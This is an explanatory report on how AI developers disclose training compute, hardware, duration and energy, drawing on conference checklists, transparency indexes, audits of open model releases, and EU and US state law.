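### What conferences ask authors

Natural language processing (NLP) conferences adopted checklists that authors fill in when they submit a paper. In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge studied an early one. Authors had to state whether they had described their computing infrastructure and the average runtime of each approach. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences did not release them with the published papers.

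ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main NLP conferences, made a new checklist compulsory in December 2021. It had strongly encouraged authors to complete earlier checklists but had not collected the answers (ACL Rolling Review, *Arr Changes December*). In 2025 it began publishing the completed forms as paper appendices (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*). NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced its own checklist in 2021 and also has authors include it in the final paper.

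The table compares the questions about compute in the two current checklists.

| | ACL Rolling Review, question C1 | NeurIPS, question 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computing infrastructure | Type of processor, memory, and whether the machines were the authors' own or a cloud provider's |
| Amount of computing | Total budget, for example in GPU-hours | Compute for each run and an estimated total |
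| Experiments and failed runs | Authors should include all experiments, and may estimate | Authors should disclose whether the project took more compute than the paper's experiments |
| Number of parameters | Yes | Not in this question |
| FLOP, energy or carbon | No | No |
| Answering "no" | Acceptable with a justification | Acceptable with a justification |

Both conferences ask authors to report the computing used for their experiments, which Aßenmacher and Heumann thought difficult to report and found in no article. ACL Rolling Review tells authors that an estimate "is better than nothing". It mentions energy only indirectly, by listing the environmental impact of training huge models among the risks that authors might discuss.

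NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review are stricter about whether authors complete the checklist than about whether they disclose the information. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them. ACL Rolling Review does the same to papers that systematically omit both the information and the reasons for omitting it, or that include a misleading checklist. Authors who answer "no" and give a proper reason break no rule at either venue.

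A developer can also truthfully answer "yes" on a checklist when a paper leaves out hardware details. Devlin and colleagues reported how many Cloud TPUs they used to train BERT and how many days it took, so they could have truthfully answered "yes" to question C1. Neither form has a separate field for the chip generation, so a reviewer would have had to notice that it was missing.

The greatest weakness of checklists is that they reach only people who submit papers. OpenAI released the GPT-4 report on its own, so no conference could have asked for the missing figures.

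### Do papers report more than in 2019?

*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises a study of 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2019 papers. Chiu compared its results with 1,000 papers from ICML 2025.

| Papers that give | NeurIPS 2019 (100 papers) | ICML 2025 (1,000 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute information | 17% | 57.3% |
| Energy use | 1% | 9.0% |
| Carbon emissions | 0% | 5.9% |
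| All three | – | 1.4% or 1.8% |

Chiu gives two values for the last row, 1.8 percent in the text and 1.4 percent in the chart. A larger problem is that the headline presents 1.8 percent as the share of papers that report their carbon footprint, although the share is 5.9 percent by Chiu's own count.

The rise in papers reporting compute information, from 17 to 57 percent, is probably much smaller than it looks. The 17 percent counts papers that gave at least some metric of compute use, but almost half of the same 100 papers gave the running time and the type of hardware. Chiu calls the 2025 category "compute metadata", which could well include papers that only state their hardware. If it does, the 57 percent should be compared with almost half, and the rise is roughly ten points instead of forty. The two samples also come from different conferences.

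The increases for energy and carbon are more convincing, because a paper either gives such a figure or doesn't. None of 100 papers gave a carbon figure, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 or 4 percent, so 5.9 percent is a real increase, though from a rate near zero.

This evidence doesn't show that checklists caused the change, because in the same years software for measuring energy became easier to use and public interest in AI's energy use grew. A proper test would compare similar conferences with and without a checklist question about compute.

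Hao, Huang and colleagues studied a larger set of papers in *Chasing Compute*, a project hosted at MIT. They started with 34,828 papers accepted by eight computer-science conferences between 2022 and 2024 and picked out those about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. They give the number of these papers as 5,889 in one place and 6,517 in another. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the GPU details from each paper ten times and kept the majority answer. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, which let them ask for unpublished figures.

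Hao and colleagues concluded that computing resources "remain insufficiently reported", although some of the conferences required a statement about them. They also wrote that papers rarely acknowledge the compute used in failed experiments, even though both current checklists cover it. Even the papers that name GPUs were hard to use because many research teams used different GPUs for different tasks, so Hao and colleagues warn that their FLOP calculations may be off.

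Reviewers have a reason to care about the answers, because the study found that papers by teams with more compute had higher acceptance rates. This is a correlation, and those teams may have had better ideas or more staff, but reviewers can't allow for compute if they don't know how much was used to produce a result.

### What large companies publish

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 items. Two researchers judged each item separately and agreed in 89 percent of cases. Nine items concern compute: the compute of the final run, the compute including experiments, duration, hardware, provider, energy, carbon emissions, water use and how the company divides its compute among teams.

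| Company | Main model | Compute items met, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 0 |
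| OpenAI | o3 | 0 |

IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, were the only companies to disclose the compute used for the final training run. All nine companies that scored any points named their compute provider, so the four with a single point earned it for that. This disclosure adds little for Google or Amazon, which run their own data centers. Meta earned its second point for emissions. It reported 1,999 tons of CO<sub>2</sub>e from training Llama 4 but received no credit for a compute total.

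IBM gave a detailed cost breakdown in its answers, without apparent harm. It estimated that its Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for finding good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for later training and its experiments. The whole project therefore cost five times as much as the final pretraining run. Another company, Writer, put its total at $7 million to $8 million, with $6 million for compute and about $1.5 million for research and development. The two companies divided similar budgets quite differently, which outsiders could not have guessed from the totals.

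Wan and colleagues, using Epoch AI's compute estimates, report that the models that probably used the most compute also had the fewest published details. The developer of Grok 3, for example, received only the point for disclosing its provider. The missing figures are therefore concentrated where outside estimates are also least certain.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates the decline in reporting because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, down from 14 a year earlier, and the researchers scored the other six from public documents. Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple were among those that declined to take part, and one unnamed company said its team was too busy.

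When a company stops publishing a figure, as AI21 Labs did with its compute and energy totals, that is a better sign of decline because it doesn't depend on how the researchers worded the items.

Most usage goes to models from the less open companies. Luccioni and colleagues looked at the 20 most-used models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came with published environmental figures, and three more came with enough information for an outside estimate. Models with neither figures nor enough information for an estimate handled 84 percent of the tokens.

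### An audit of 41 releases

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward*, checked 41 releases from 17 families of downloadable models, published up to August 2026. They applied 24 items from the transparency index to pretraining alone. Of these releases, 27 were "open weights", meaning that people can download the model but have limited information about how the developer made it. The other 14 also came with training code and detailed information about the training text.

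Four of the 24 items concern compute.

| Item | What the developer has to publish | Open weights (27) | Fully open (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A total for the final run and how the developer measured or estimated it | 0 | 2 |
| Duration | The elapsed time and the chip-hours, with the type of chip | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips for this particular model | 9 | 10 |
| Provider | Who owned the computers | 6 | 11 |

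OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT met the compute item, and Llama 1 and BLOOM met the duration item, but no release met both. BLOOM and Cerebras-GPT each met three of the four items, the most of any release.

Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases in the same model family and found that reporting got worse more often than it improved. The score, out of 24, fell in eleven pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. For the compute items alone, they counted six gains and ten losses.

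DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its first three releases to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. V3 gained the point for hardware but lost two that earlier releases had earned by describing how they processed their training text. V3.2 lost the hardware point again, and V4-Flash lost the point for stating which earlier models it derived from. The first and latest releases both met none of the compute items, so V3 was the exception and the falling score doesn't show that DeepSeek grew more secretive about compute overall.

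When scoring a model, Islam and Zaman counted an older document only if the developer had stated that it still applied to that model. A company that trained two models on the same cluster but mentioned the cluster only once would lose the point for the second model. They recommend that each report list which earlier descriptions remain valid, which would take a developer little work.

The sample is not representative. The audit generally required a technical report and excluded models that only the developer can run, so the industry as a whole very likely reports less than these 41 releases suggest. Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT for the first round of scoring. Both then checked every item against the documents, but the second checker saw the existing scores and may have been influenced by them.

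By the same standard, two of the nine models from 2018 to 2020 would probably meet the item on compute, compared with two of 41 in the audit. The two are ELECTRA, for which Clark and colleagues gave FLOP totals and explained their counting in an appendix, and GPT, for which OpenAI published a total and the formula behind it. Both samples are small and hand-picked, but they don't support the idea that developers now publish compute totals more often.

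### Why partial figures count as missing

Llama 3.1 scored zero for compute, although Meta had published a total of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The item also requires the developer to explain how it measured or estimated the number, and Islam and Zaman found no explanation in Meta's report.

This requirement makes sense because readers cannot tell from a total alone whether it leaves out the backward pass's extra work, includes fine-tuning or counts a multiply-add as one operation. Readers could discover that Clark and colleagues' totals were about a third too low only because the team had listed its assumptions.

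Meta's score of zero for compute makes the gap look worse than it is. The standard formula shows how Meta must have calculated its total, and the published GPU-hours are consistent with it. Yet Llama 3.1 has the same compute score as Mistral 7B, which met none of the four items. Readers who want to know whether a total exists for a particular model need the evidence for that model, because the score doesn't show this.

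The same problem arises with duration. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which works out to about 57 days. The release earned the point for hardware but not the one for duration, which requires a developer to state both elapsed time and chip-hours. Wan and colleagues, using the same wording, credited DeepSeek for the duration of R1, which it built on V3. The two teams were judging different models, but the results suggest that careful people can apply the item differently.

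The index can also award a point when there is no figure. If a company trains on a cloud provider's machines and doesn't know the energy use, it can earn the point by stating this and naming the provider. Wan and colleagues introduced this rule after talking to companies. It is fair to the companies, but a rising score might not mean that readers get any more figures.

### Popular models on Hugging Face

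Reporting was also poor by the loosest test. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, set out to examine 4,000 of the site's most-downloaded models in May 2026. They report results for 3,876. A program searched each model's description page, research paper and code for signs of the chips used in training, and found none for at least 40 percent of the models.

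A "sign" could be as little as a mention of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. It shows that the code works on Nvidia chips, but not which chips the developer trained on, how many or for how long. The program found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 models, and most of these would probably fail the hardware item that Islam and Zaman used. But Ríos and colleagues say they left out some chip makers, including Cerebras and SambaNova, so the 40 percent may include a few developers who did report their hardware.

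Small and older models also get more downloads, and many of them are other people's adaptations of published models. Someone who fine-tunes a model for an afternoon may not think the GPU is worth mentioning.

Ríos and colleagues found that two closed companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have publicly used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither discloses which chips trained which model. Readers therefore cannot estimate a model's FLOPs from its hardware and training time.

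Ríos and colleagues also want developers to report the hardware that runs a finished model, since it can change the model's answers. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and different chips add in different orders. The paper cites a test in which GLM-4.6's accuracy on the same science questions ranged from about 0 to 85 percent, depending on which company ran the model. Most of this gap must come from faulty set-ups rather than rounding, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell how much each contributed.

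### What fuller reporting looks like

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are among the best documented. The institute publishes their training code and training text, and its researchers have measured the energy and computing used for them. The table shows how three releases did on the compute items in Islam and Zaman's audit.

| | OLMo 1 | OLMo 2 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, out of 24 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
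| Compute of the final run | No | Yes | No |
| Duration | No | No | No |
| Type and number of chips | No | No | Yes |
| Provider | Yes | Yes | No |

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 report the same number of items, but OLMo 3 adds three and drops three that OLMo 2 reported. The documents included in the count do not give the same set of compute figures for both models.

The institute had published far more. Morrison, Smith and Strubell's separate study of Olmo 3 gives the GPU-hours of the final runs and of the whole project, broken down by training stage. A university group would need these figures to plan a similar project, and could not get them from a FLOP total or the chip count. Islam and Zaman worked mainly from technical reports and closely associated documents, so they apparently gave the release no credit for the study. A line in the technical report pointing to the study would have helped both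 auditors and readers.

Open training code and text can also help readers work out figures that no document reports. A reader can count the tokens exactly, whereas outsiders still have to guess the passage length for BERT-Large. Someone with the right GPUs can time the training code over a few hours and estimate how long the full run would take. Strubell and colleagues measured the power draw of several 2018 models in much this way.

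The method shows the resources a run would use on the reader's machines, not those the institute used, and it doesn't cover trials or failed runs. Readers can learn about those only if the developer records and publishes them.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union to prepare technical documentation. Under Article 53 and an annex to the Act, this must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. A company that doesn't know the energy use may estimate it from the compute.

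Companies must give this documentation to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, or to national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Officials must protect any business secrets it contains. Businesses that build products on a model receive a shorter description that covers its design and number of parameters but not its compute, training time or energy use. The public receives a summary of the training text. The Act therefore doesn't directly help a researcher who wants to compare two models or check an estimate of their emissions.

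The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, provides a form for meeting these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The form has fields for elapsed days of training, chip-days by chip type, total compute, energy in megawatt-hours, and the methods behind the compute and energy figures. Dividing chip-days by elapsed days gives the average number of chips. A completed form would contain more of this information than any of the nine papers from 2018 to 2020. It would probably satisfy the compute and duration items that nearly all of the 41 releases failed, but only the regulator would see it.

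The EU AI Act exempts many smaller open models from its documentation requirement. A developer qualifies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters and design, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The exemption makes sense for small teams, since it spares them paperwork for a model they give away. But it also lets a company release a model's parameters without publishing details of its training or giving the regulator a compute figure.

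A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a model's training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Outsiders can infer at best a rough minimum for a listed model's training compute, because the Commission can also add models below the threshold for other reasons.

These duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, including by demanding documents and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began, which in December 2026 still covers GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3. Outsiders can't judge compliance from what companies publish, because a company can meet its duty without publishing any figures.

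Companies that signed the code scored slightly higher than others in the transparency index, according to Wan and colleagues. But most of the difference came from items such as usage policies, not from compute. The researchers asked for most of the information before the law's duties took effect, so their results provide little evidence about whether the law works.

Public buyers could ask for more than the law requires. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for use by German public authorities. They assessed energy consumption and provider transparency as well as answer quality, and noted that Article 53 makes documentation more important to these customers. If an authority chose between two similar models on this basis, companies would have a commercial reason to publish, which the index and the conferences can't offer.

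### What American state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report with each new model above this threshold, covering matters such as its intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Neither the report nor the framework has to include the compute total, the chips or the training time. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

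In both states, compute determines which companies the law covers, not what they have to disclose. When a developer publishes a report because the California law requires it, readers can tell that the model passed the threshold, but not whether it took slightly more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or ten times as many.

California's compute threshold may also miss some of the world's most capable models. Anthropic has said that most of its leading models used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which, taken literally, would put them outside the state's definition of a frontier model.

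Whether a training run crosses a legal threshold can also depend on how its operations are counted. The European Commission has published guidelines on estimating training compute, either from the hardware and its running time or from the model's design. California's law sets its threshold as a number of operations but doesn't specify whether a multiply-add counts as one or two. Epoch AI counts it as two, so a run of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by its method would come to about 0.75 × 10<sup>26</sup> for a developer who counts it as one, and would fall below the threshold.
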